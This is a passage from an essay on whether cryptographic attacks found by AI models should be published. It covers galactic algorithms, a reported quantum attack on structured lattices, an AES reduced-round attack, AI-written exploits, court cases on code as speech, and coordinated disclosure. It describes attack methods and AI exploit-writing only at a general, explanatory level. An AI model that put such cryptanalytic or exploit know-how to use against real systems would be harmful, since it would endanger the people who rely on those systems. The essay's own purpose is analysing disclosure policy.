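In 2010 the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan named such methods galactic algorithms, meaning algorithms that beat their rivals only on inputs too large ever to occur in practice. Researchers value these algorithms because of how the field compares methods. It uses asymptotic running time, which measures how the work grows as the input grows and ignores fixed factors. This measure shows what is possible on large enough inputs, though nobody may ever reach those sizes.

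An extreme example is the multiplication method that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven presented in 2019. It multiplies two n-digit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n log n, which many researchers believe is the best possible. Their proof of that speed applies only once the numbers have about 2 to the power 1729¹² digits, an exponent that is itself 39 digits long. The fast test of Robertson and Seymour is also galactic, even when the list of forbidden minors is known. David Johnson estimated in 1987 that the fixed factor for a forbidden graph with only four points is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one before.

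Galactic algorithms support the view that a gap remains, but not the proposed rule. The rule assumes that the dangerous step is turning a principle into a recipe. With a galactic algorithm, that step may be easy, and the obstacle is running the recipe. An answerer could release a galactic attack as a finished program and do no more harm than by explaining the idea. The harm would depend on the computing resources the attack needs, which can't be judged from how general or specific a sentence is.

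### The quantum attack on structured lattices

The most important galactic result so far for cryptography in practical use appeared on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices. It had already shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the findings came from unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. NIST published both standards in 2024 to replace schemes such as RSA.

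Both standards hide a secret among the points of a lattice, a regular grid of the kind HAWK also uses. The owner of a key picks a secret list of small numbers and publishes a table of random numbers. The owner then multiplies each row of the table by the secret, entry by entry, adds up the results, and publishes each total with a small random error added. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. If the totals were exact, anyone could recover the secret with school algebra. Because of the errors, an attacker has to find the lattice point nearest to a given point in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, or LWE.

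In an unstructured scheme, every entry of the table is chosen independently. A structured scheme saves space by choosing only the first row at random and shifting it to get the others. With four entries to a row, the table would be

(a, b, c, d)
(−d, a, b, c)
(−c, −d, a, b)
(−b, −c, −d, a).

Each row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, and the entry that falls off the end returns at the front with its sign changed, so four numbers describe a table of sixteen. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA the rows have 256 entries, so 256 numbers describe a block of 65,536. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, uses a square of four such blocks. Its public key is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for the smallest version of FrodoKEM, a well-known unstructured scheme. But the shifting pattern is a symmetry, and attackers can exploit symmetries, as they did with HAWK.

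The length of a row is the degree, n, and the number of blocks along the side of the square is the rank, k. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, assessed the result. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, ignoring minor factors, as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. For fixed k, this is n^O(log n), where O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n.

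A running time of this form is quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. In the simplest case the multiple is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, which gives these numbers of steps:

| n | polynomial, n² | quasi-polynomial, n^(log n) | exponential, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹⁶ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2²⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2³² | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

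When a scheme's designers fear a better attack, they usually make the keys longer. Doubling n squares the work an exponential attack requires, but it helps much less against a quasi-polynomial attack. In the table, raising n from 256 to 1,024 adds only 36 to that attack's exponent.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256 so that every version can use the same fast arithmetic, and they reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which raises the rank. The new attack gains its advantage as n increases, so that advantage doesn't grow at the higher levels. The rank appears in the exponent of the attack's running time, so the formula gives a longer running time at those levels.

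Keeping n at 256 protects the standards only because the attack is impractical at that size. The number of steps depends heavily on the multiple hidden in O(log n). At n = 256, a multiple of 1 gives 2⁶⁴ steps, but a multiple of 16 gives 2¹⁰²⁴. With help from AI models and on assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of either standard. NIST meant ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which it put at 2¹⁴³ operations on an ordinary computer. The new attack is thus slower than existing ones by a factor larger than the number of steps any computer could carry out.

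Three of the paper's reviewers, who asked not to be named, told NPR that the attack was completely impractical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). NPR gave the figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as a number of quantum bits, but the reviewers' own statement gives it as a number of operations. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that the attack mattered only in a world with quantum computers the size of the Earth or larger.

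Anthropic wrote that the result lowered "our long-term confidence in structured lattices", in a statement quoted in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. The other three papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, and it reported no better attack on any mainstream unstructured scheme. These findings help a cryptographer choose a design for the next thirty years but don't help anyone read encrypted messages today. The rule about principles and recipes was meant to produce that outcome, which occurred here even though Anthropic published the whole method.

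### The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. It cites no paper for them, but traces them to OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) a month earlier. The disproof illustrates how small an asymptotic gain can be.

The hypothesis concerns 3SAT puzzles, which have n switches and a set of rules, each involving at most three switches. The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed ε greater than zero, no algorithm solves all such puzzles in 2^(εn) steps. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found an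 algorithm that does. OpenAI dated its proof to 16 October and checked it the next day with Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent review.

As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report it, the new running time is

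2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. If the hidden multiple is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction equals 1 for a puzzle with 65,536 switches, so the method saves nothing. It falls to a half when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Older algorithms already solve 3SAT in about 2^(0.39n) steps, and under the same assumptions the new one would be faster only for puzzles with more than 10¹⁶⁰ switches.

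In principle, a faster way to solve these puzzles would also break almost any cipher faster, because a programmer can write the search for a key as a 3SAT puzzle. But a puzzle that describes a real cipher has thousands of switches or more, while the key may have only 128 bits. Guessing such a key takes at most 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far faster than a method whose exponent is close to the number of switches.

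Brunner and colleagues found that even theorists lose little from the disproof of the ETH. Many proofs that a problem is hard had assumed the ETH, but Brunner and colleagues showed that a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict, yields almost the same conclusions for many of these problems, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Williams, who had long doubted the ETH, told AFP that the disproof was "still a theoretical result", though it might open the way to much more efficient computing (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

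### Impossible data and mistaken proofs

Some attacks require data from the target as well as computing power. AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, scrambles each message block in repeated rounds, and the version with a 128-bit key has ten. The attack that Claude Mythos Preview improved works on a version with only seven. It also requires the attacker to choose 2¹⁰⁵ messages and get the target to encrypt them all under the same secret key. Encrypting a billion messages a second, the target would need about 1.3 million billion years. Anthropic itself described the attack as completely impractical.

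The model did still improve the attack. The earlier version built a large table and looked up 256 values in it, because the attacker had to guess one unknown quantity. The model found a fingerprint that doesn't depend on that quantity, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the overall gain is still 200 to 800 times. Anyone could now read the idea, program it and test parts of it, but they would still lack the 2¹⁰⁵ messages.

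Attacks that nobody can run are also hard to verify. Anthropic reported that the model took a week to find the AES attack, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They could check the HAWK attack by running the program and seeing whether it produced a secret key.

Lattice cryptography has had false alarms for this reason. On 10 April 2024, Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) that a quantum algorithm could solve certain forms of LWE in polynomial time. Unlike the 2026 attack, it was supposed to work on unstructured lattices too. It required the errors to be very small relative to the number at which the arithmetic wraps round, and Chen noted that it did not break the schemes NIST had chosen, but cryptographers feared that someone would extend it. Eight days later, Chen announced that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had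 independently found a mistake in the ninth step. He did not know how to fix it and withdrew the claim.

Something similar happened in August 2026, when a preprint claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, a puzzle about hidden symmetries whose solution would threaten lattice schemes. The alarm lasted about a week, according to *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then produced a computer-checked proof that the algorithm needs at least 2^(n/9) steps, allowing for how seldom it succeeds (Bernstein, 2026). That is exponential, so the algorithm does not provide the claimed speed-up.

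A reader who hears a principle from a fallible source must check whether it is true, which may take experts weeks if the claim is subtle. This need for checking is a weak safeguard against a superhuman answerer, which would presumably make fewer mistakes and could attach a proof that a computer can check, as OpenAI did for its disproof of the ETH.

### Turning a software flaw into a reliable exploit

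In software, closing the gap mostly takes skill and knowledge of the target. The agent in *Patch-to-PoC* crashed the Linux kernel, but a crash is only the first step toward a working exploit. Modern systems place a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite data must also find the right address. Details that work on one version of a program fail on the next. An exploit that succeeds half the time may be useless, because each failure can crash the target and alert its owner.

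Studies of state hacking support the same conclusion on a larger scale. Rebecca Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the advantage in cyber conflict depends on the skills and organisation of the two sides and does not follow from the technology itself. Her main case was Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. She concluded that it very probably cost the attackers much more than the defenders. Besides exploits, the attackers needed detailed knowledge of how that plant controlled its machines.

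Max Smeets reached a related conclusion in *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book about why most states struggle to build a military cyber force. He argued that such a force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and that people matter most. On this account, a state given a list of software flaws would still be far from able to mount a sustained campaign.

Both works appeared before AI systems could write exploits well, and results since then have weakened the argument about skill. In July 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos Preview had autonomously found and exploited vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company tried it on, including several major cryptographic libraries. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it doesn't give a success rate or describe the defences in place. It does report exploits, though, and not only crashes. In CryptanalysisBench,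 Mythos 5 broke more schemes when it had longer to work, so some of its failures came from a lack of time rather than skill. Anyone with access to such a system can get from it much of the skill that Slayton and Smeets described.

Knowledge of the target remains a bigger obstacle. An answerer has no information about how a company's network is laid out or who monitors it unless the reader supplies it. An AI agent that can explore a network may gather some of this information, though agents failed on complex web services in the 2025 tests. In Smeets's terms, AI now provides exploits and many of the tools, but much less of the infrastructure and organisation. This gap matters a great deal for an operation like Stuxnet, but much less for a criminal who will attack any machine with the flaw.

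Software is also the field where the gap between a general insight and a working method most closely matches the rule, because someone with neither the skills nor AI tools could not turn a general account of memory errors into a reliable exploit. But as tools that close the gap become common, it stops fewer attackers and protects fewer people.

### How long a gap lasts

One objection is that attacks become more efficient. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, accepted that the lattice attack was no imminent danger, but wrote that constants "can be and very often are improved". The reviewers partly agree. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect a better version of the attack in the near future, but treats it as an open question whether improvements will make the actual standards any easier to break.

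The work needed for some attacks has fallen very fast. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ units of work. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack on the same version that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. At a billion encryptions a second, an hour is about 2⁴² encryptions, so the work fell by a factor of very roughly 2⁴⁴. The full cipher remains unbroken, and Anthropic had not finished analysing the attack. But anyone who had relied on the old figure for 13 rounds would have greatly overestimated the work needed to break that version.

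In factoring, hardware and engineering can close a gap while the principle stays the same. Peter Shor published his quantum method for factoring large numbers in 1994, when no machine could run it. In 2023 Oded Regev found a variant that needs fewer quantum operations as the numbers grow, the first improvement of that kind in nearly thirty years. Martin Ekerå, a Swedish government cryptographer, cautioned in Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) that beating the best existing versions in practice would take further work. Better arithmetic and error correction brought larger practical gains. In 2019 Ekerå and Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million quantum bits. By 2025 these improvements had brought Gidney's estimate below one million, although the computation would take days instead of hours.

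Engineering alone is unlikely to make the lattice attack practical. It usually divides the running time by some factor, and dividing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by a million still leaves about 2⁹⁸⁰. A practical attack would need a smaller multiple in the exponent. With n at 256 and the other factors left out, the running time is 2^(64c), where c is that multiple, so c would have to fall to about 2 for the running time to reach 2¹²⁸. That would take another idea, which may not exist.

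Mathematicians do sometimes lower the exponent in a proven bound, but this may not improve the best practical attack. Two 2026 papers by Gao, Feng and Hu, both cited in *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission* (2026), deal with finding the shortest nonzero vector in an n-dimensional lattice. The first proved that 2^(0.7314n) steps are enough, and the second reduced this to 2^(0.5596n). In 400 dimensions, the proven bound fell from about 2²⁹³ steps to about 2²²⁴. Attackers gained no obvious benefit, because the methods they use take about 2^(0.292n) steps, or about 2¹¹⁷ in 400 dimensions, by an unproven estimate.

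Even a gap that eventually closes gives defenders time. That may be enough for a signature scheme, which they can replace before anyone can forge signatures. But an opponent can record encrypted messages now and read them once the method becomes practical, so a gap of twenty years does not protect a secret that must last for thirty.

A superhuman answerer could also shorten the wait by making the improvements itself. A reader with a galactic attack might ask why it is so slow, and then which part of the calculation is unnecessary. Each reply could be a general principle without instructions. A rule applied to each reply separately would permit all of them, even if the last one made the attack fast enough to use.

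## The view that such findings should be published so that defenders can act

Defenders of a cipher or a program cannot repair a weakness until they know about it. If an opponent has also found it, secrecy leaves the defenders exposed with no benefit to them. On this view, an answerer would be wrong to withhold a flaw it found, even if explaining the flaw amounted to supplying an attack, because the explanation is as useful for finding and replacing weak systems as for breaking into them.

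Publication also gives the attack to people who did not have it. Whether publishing is still worthwhile depends largely on how fast defenders can act, and they can usually repair a software flaw much faster than they can replace a mathematically broken cipher.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it, so that only the key has to be secret. This is practical because an army can replace a lost key the same day, but if it loses a secret design it relied on, it must re-equip and retrain everyone who used it.

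The principle also explains how cryptographers decide what to trust. Nobody has proved outright that AES or RSA is secure. Where proofs exist, they usually show only that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, and cryptographers believe the problem is hard because capable people have tried and failed to solve it. To choose AES, NIST published 15 candidate designs in 1998 and let rival designers attack them for two years before picking one.

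That kind of evidence is weak if people who succeed keep quiet, because a better attacker might have succeeded years ago where those who publish failed. CIRG, the group of cryptographers that assessed Anthropic's lattice results, therefore asked AI companies to report not only their successes but also what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

The MIFARE Classic, a chip card used for public transport and building access, is a standard example of the risk of relying on secrecy. Its maker, NXP, kept the cipher secret, but in 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands reconstructed it and found it weak enough that they could clone cards. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop them from publishing. The court refused, partly because it thought any damage would come from the sale of a flawed chip rather than from an article about it.

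Kerckhoffs, however, was advising designers to assume that the enemy knows the cipher. His principle supports publishing a newly discovered attack only if we also assume that opponents probably have it already or soon will.

The history of MD5 gives that assumption some support. MD5 is a hash function that certificate authorities once used when vouching for websites. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published pairs of inputs with the same MD5 hash, but some authorities kept using MD5. In December 2008 another group used a stronger version of the attack to forge an authority's credentials. They warned browser makers in advance and withheld their code, and the company whose certificates they had exploited stopped signing them with MD5 almost immediately. But Microsoft had overlooked a licensing service that still relied on MD5. Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, spread partly by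 using a Microsoft signature that its makers had forged through that service. Analysts found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack, so secrecy among academics would not necessarily have stopped them.

The case also suggests that publishing a finding does not ensure that defenders will act on it in time. A large, well-staffed company had still not removed MD5 everywhere when Flame was discovered, eight years after the first public break.

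### Systems that nobody can replace in time

Some devices are much harder to fix than Microsoft's service was. A hardware root of trust, often fixed in a chip at the factory, checks whether a device's built-in software, or firmware, is genuine. If the signature scheme behind that check fails, an attacker can install altered firmware, and the manufacturer may have no way to change the check remotely. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, warned about this in December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the agency told buyers that new devices without quantum-resistant protection might need costly hardware replacement.

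Large organisations are slow to replace cryptography even when they can. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has asked large organisations to have a migration plan by 2028 and to finish migrating by 2035. Chris Hickman, chief security officer of Keyfactor, warned in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that critical infrastructure and organisations short of money may not be able to keep up.

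Messages that an opponent has already recorded are the hardest case for publication, because no later repair protects them. The NSA believes that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Publishing a practical attack on the cipher used would let every opponent with such a collection read it, while keeping the attack secret would limit that ability to the finder.

Defenders do have some quick options. The NSA told operators that they can often reduce their exposure just by changing server settings to use TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects most web traffic. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, TLS 1.3 supports hybrid key exchange, which combines a conventional method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker must break both. Where nothing can be upgraded, the NSA advises isolating the system and watching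 its traffic. That may be hard to do for a hospital device or a power station that has to stay connected.

Courts have sometimes accepted the argument for restraint. In 2013 Volkswagen and other claimants persuaded an English judge to stop Flavio Garcia and two other researchers from publishing an analysis of Megamos Crypto, the cipher in a chip that stops thieves from starting a car without its key. Owners could not fix the weakness with a download, because it was in hardware inside the cars and their keys. The researchers published the paper two years later without one sentence that described part of the chip's calculation.

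In the end, apparently only one sentence was still in dispute, which is unsurprising in a field where a short statement can be as useful as a program. But the researchers had recovered the cipher from software that had been on sale online since 2009, so a determined thief could have started with the same software. The order certainly delayed scientists and car owners, but it is unknown how many thieves it delayed.

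### Inman's appeal and the review scheme of 1981

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious research on ciphers and kept nearly all of it secret. That changed when academics invented public-key cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its conferences on cryptography might violate arms export law. The inventors of RSA delayed mailing copies of their paper, which they had offered to readers of *Scientific American*, while MIT's lawyers checked whether doing so was legal. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then withdrew both after protests.

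Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, made the argument publicly in a January 1979 speech, saying that unrestricted public discussion of cryptology could damage the government's ability to read foreign communications and protect its own. Critics worried that the government had too much power over private research in the field, but Inman was concerned that it had too little.

His argument applied to ideas as well as instructions. A published theorem could lead a foreign government to abandon a cipher that the NSA was reading, even if nobody turned the theorem into a program. The defenders in that case were the NSA's targets, so publication hurt the agency to the extent that it helped them.

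At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group of academics, with the NSA's general counsel among its members. In February 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and an advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors could still refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, who had been the applicant in one of the two patent cases, dissented. He argued that the controls were unnecessary and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everybody else.

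Advance review works only if everyone who sees a paper keeps it private, including the reviewers, who are the people best able to understand it. In 1989, Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### Is source code speech or a device?

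Although review was voluntary, US law in the early 1990s still treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Putting a program on the internet could count as export. Several people challenged the rule under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, so judges had to decide whether a program is a description of a method or a machine that carries it out.

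Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* prints the source code of several ciphers. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export the book freely but needed a licence to export a disk containing the same code. He sued and lost. In 1996 the trial judge, Charles Richey, assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech. He accepted that the government was controlling the disk because machine-readable code would make it easier for foreign targets to encrypt their messages, not because it objected to any idea in the code.

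That ruling restricted only the electronic form of a cipher and not its printed description, so the only barrier between the two was the work of typing. In 1997 volunteers in Europe showed how low that barrier was by scanning more than 6,000 printed pages, which the publisher had lawfully exported from the US, and rebuilding the encryption program PGP from them.

Daniel Bernstein's case began when, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he noticed that the export rules covered ciphers but not hash functions. He wrote a short program called Snuffle to show that a hash function could be turned into a cipher. Snuffle hashes the secret key together with the text encrypted so far, then combines the result with the next piece of the message. A programmer could write a similar cipher from that description. Officials at first told Bernstein that he needed a licence for his explanation of Snuffle as well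 as for the code, but later dropped the requirement for the explanation.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing system gave officials too much power to stop publication in advance. The dissenting judge thought code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer. The ruling never became binding precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules, largely exempting publicly available source code.

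Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had received the same kind of answer as Karn, this time about a chapter of his own textbook. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that people export encryption code mainly for what it does. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The judges also held that code has a function as well as expressing ideas, and that the government may regulate that function if it has a strong enough reason.

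The fourth case concerned DeCSS, a program for unscrambling DVDs. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, appealed against the order that barred him from posting it. In November 2001 another appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld the order, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock films. The judges reasoned that a blueprint or a recipe achieves nothing until a person reads it, understands it and decides to act, whereas code can take effect almost immediately, with little more than a click.

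The proposed rule for an answerer separates general statements from detailed ones, but none of these courts did. Karn could export a complete algorithm as long as it was on paper. The most important factor was how much a person still had to do, and the judges in *Corley* assumed that someone must understand written instructions before anything happens. An AI coding tool weakens that assumption. If a user can paste a paragraph of English into such a tool and receive a working program, the paragraph is closer to Corley's code than to the court's recipe. The rulings also limit only what the US government may forbid. A company that trains its system to withhold an attack is making its own editorial choice, which the First Amendment does not prevent.

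### Coordinated disclosure

Software researchers have settled on a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can repair it, and the two agree on a date for telling the public. Google's research team Project Zero gives a company 90 days to release a patch. If the company meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. Without a deadline, companies sometimes left reported flaws unrepaired for years.

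The arrangement works because software usually has an owner who can repair its flaws. A small number of people can write the patch in private, and by the time attackers learn the details, many users are safe. The patch itself reveals much about the flaw, as the experiments with automatic exploit-writing showed, so publishing the details afterwards gives attackers little extra help and gives users a reason to install the patch quickly.

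A mathematical discovery about factoring would have no owner who could fix the problem. Every user of RSA would have to switch to another system, and telling all of them in confidence would amount to publishing the discovery. The closest thing to a patch is a new standard, which takes years to agree on and even longer to install.

Some cases fall in between. In early 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that Infineon chips generated RSA keys from primes of a special form, which made many of the keys possible to factor. They told Infineon in February and announced the flaw in October. Estonia's government, which had put the chips in about 750,000 identity cards, learned of the problem at the end of August. The faulty routine was inside the cards, but they could also use elliptic-curve keys, a different kind of public-key cryptography, so officials moved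 citizens to those over the internet. In November they suspended the old certificates of anyone who had not yet updated. Delaying publication for eight months was enough because there was one manufacturer and the cards already supported an alternative. Cryptographers use the term "agility" for this ability to change methods, and CIRG recommends designing systems to have it.

A little arithmetic shows why the time needed for repair matters so much. Let M be the time that defenders need to finish a repair after a warning, and R the time that an opponent needs to work out the attack from that warning. A warning without details then leaves systems exposed for

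M − R,

or not at all if R is longer than M. Publishing the details reduces R to roughly zero, so the exposure lasts for the whole of M. If a software company needs three months and attackers would need a year, a private warning avoids all the exposure. If governments need 20 years and a rival laboratory would need three, withholding the details reduces the exposure from 20 years to 17.

Details can also shorten M, because defenders who understand a weakness choose better replacements and have a stronger reason to pay for them. Full publication is better if it speeds up the repair by more than R. That is quite plausible when the repair takes decades and an opponent needs only a few years, but very unlikely when a patch takes weeks. Telling no one is usually worst, because the repair does not begin until an attack is discovered. These calculations leave out recorded messages, which are a reason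 for restraint, and theft of the secret, which is a reason for openness. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* noted that attackers might steal any cipher-breaking algorithm that an AI company kept to itself.

### Two weeks in November 2026

Anthropic followed a version of coordinated disclosure with its lattice results. On 16 November it sent them to several cryptographers, including future members of CIRG, and it also gave drafts to the US government. The recipients had no way to patch a lattice, so their job was to decide whether the results were correct and whether anyone was in danger.

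Word got out before they had finished. On 26 November the journal *Nature* published an explainer on a rumour that AI had cracked internet encryption. According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, Aaronson wrote on his blog the next day that a breakthrough was coming but posed no imminent danger to any system in use. That weekend an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, shared a link to a page on CIRG's new website that contained only a promise of a statement. The site listed 21 experts from institutions such as MIT, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. Readers reasonably wondered why so many eminent cryptographers had formed a group to review incidents.

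The rumour also shifted to RSA, although Anthropic's papers reported no new attack on it. Elon Musk said he had heard from a few people that an AI laboratory might have broken RSA with 2048-bit keys. On Monday 30 November, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said its experts were intensively reviewing claims of such a break (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*).

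Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom Anthropic had briefed, caused one leak while trying to keep the secret. He posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it, but anyone who guesses the text behind a hash can confirm the guess. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to try plausible titles until one produced the same hash. From the title alone, Aaronson could tell his readers which problems could no longer be assumed to resist quantum computers, hours before he could read how this had been shown.

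Anthropic released the papers that night. CIRG published its assessment the same day and advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. It also recommended that users of those standards choose the highest security level they could support, and that standards bodies approve alternatives based on different mathematics.

### Was the delay worth it?

Aaronson could not see why Anthropic had waited once the rumours began, given that nobody was in imminent danger. An embargo normally protects people while they repair something, but nobody could have repaired anything here in two weeks. He also described how awkward it is to know of an embargoed result. When commenters asked him directly what he had heard, he refused to lie, and many people then accused him of spreading rumours.

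Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had received an advance copy, objected less to the delay than to Anthropic's silence during it. Before publication, he had reassured people that Bitcoin and Ethereum were unaffected as they then worked. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the next day he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to calm people down.

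In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argued that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any real system, and that outsiders should have waited for the reviewers' judgement. She conceded that the announcement of a body meant to calm people had fed the speculation. She recommended more such institutions and more patience from commentators.

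A good argument for advance review, even of a result that turns out to be harmless, is that someone has to establish that it is harmless. Estimating how much computation the attack would need took work, and the public had more reason to believe independent cryptographers than the company announcing the discovery. Without review, the title would have alarmed specialists, and nobody would have had a trusted account of what the result implied. Chen's mistaken quantum algorithm of 2024 went straight to the public and worried cryptographers for eight days. But public readers also found Chen's error, and they took less time than Anthropic's private review.

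The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic could have withheld the proofs for checking and still announced, once the rumours had spread, that its work was not about RSA. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026) proposes a general version of this approach, with a short, dated public assessment of what reviewers have established, what remains confidential, and when to expect the next update. It notes that guidance on coordinated disclosure already covers preliminary advice when news leaks early. In 2025, Project Zero similarly began naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

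### The agencies' statement of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's release, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) published a joint statement, which Matishak and Martin (2026) quote from in *Feds*. The agencies wrote that AI developers had told them of findings that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

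The agencies named neither the discoveries nor the systems. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), they reached their judgement with the companies involved, and they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to gain the same AI capabilities. Taken literally, their wording could describe a threat that is immediate but narrow, or one that is widespread but some years away. It was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers, since the NSA referred to several companies. The next day, Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still urged businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

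The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) shows that the NSA's warning left unclear how defenders should respond. The investor Nic Carter suggested that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or to solve the related problem behind elliptic curves, or the NSA was worried about lattices. The first explanation would be a reason to move from RSA to lattice schemes as fast as possible, while the second would be a reason to look for a different replacement or use a hybrid.

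The NSA's separate technical guidance was more informative than the joint statement. It kept the lattice standards and required their highest settings, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, for national security systems. It also suggested 3072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for equipment that could not yet be upgraded. The NSA would have been reckless to give this advice if it knew of an attack on the lattice standards or RSA that needed little computing power, so the guidance is some evidence against the most frightening rumours. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the NSA also told operators to speed up a migration for which a presidential order of June 2026 had already set deadlines.

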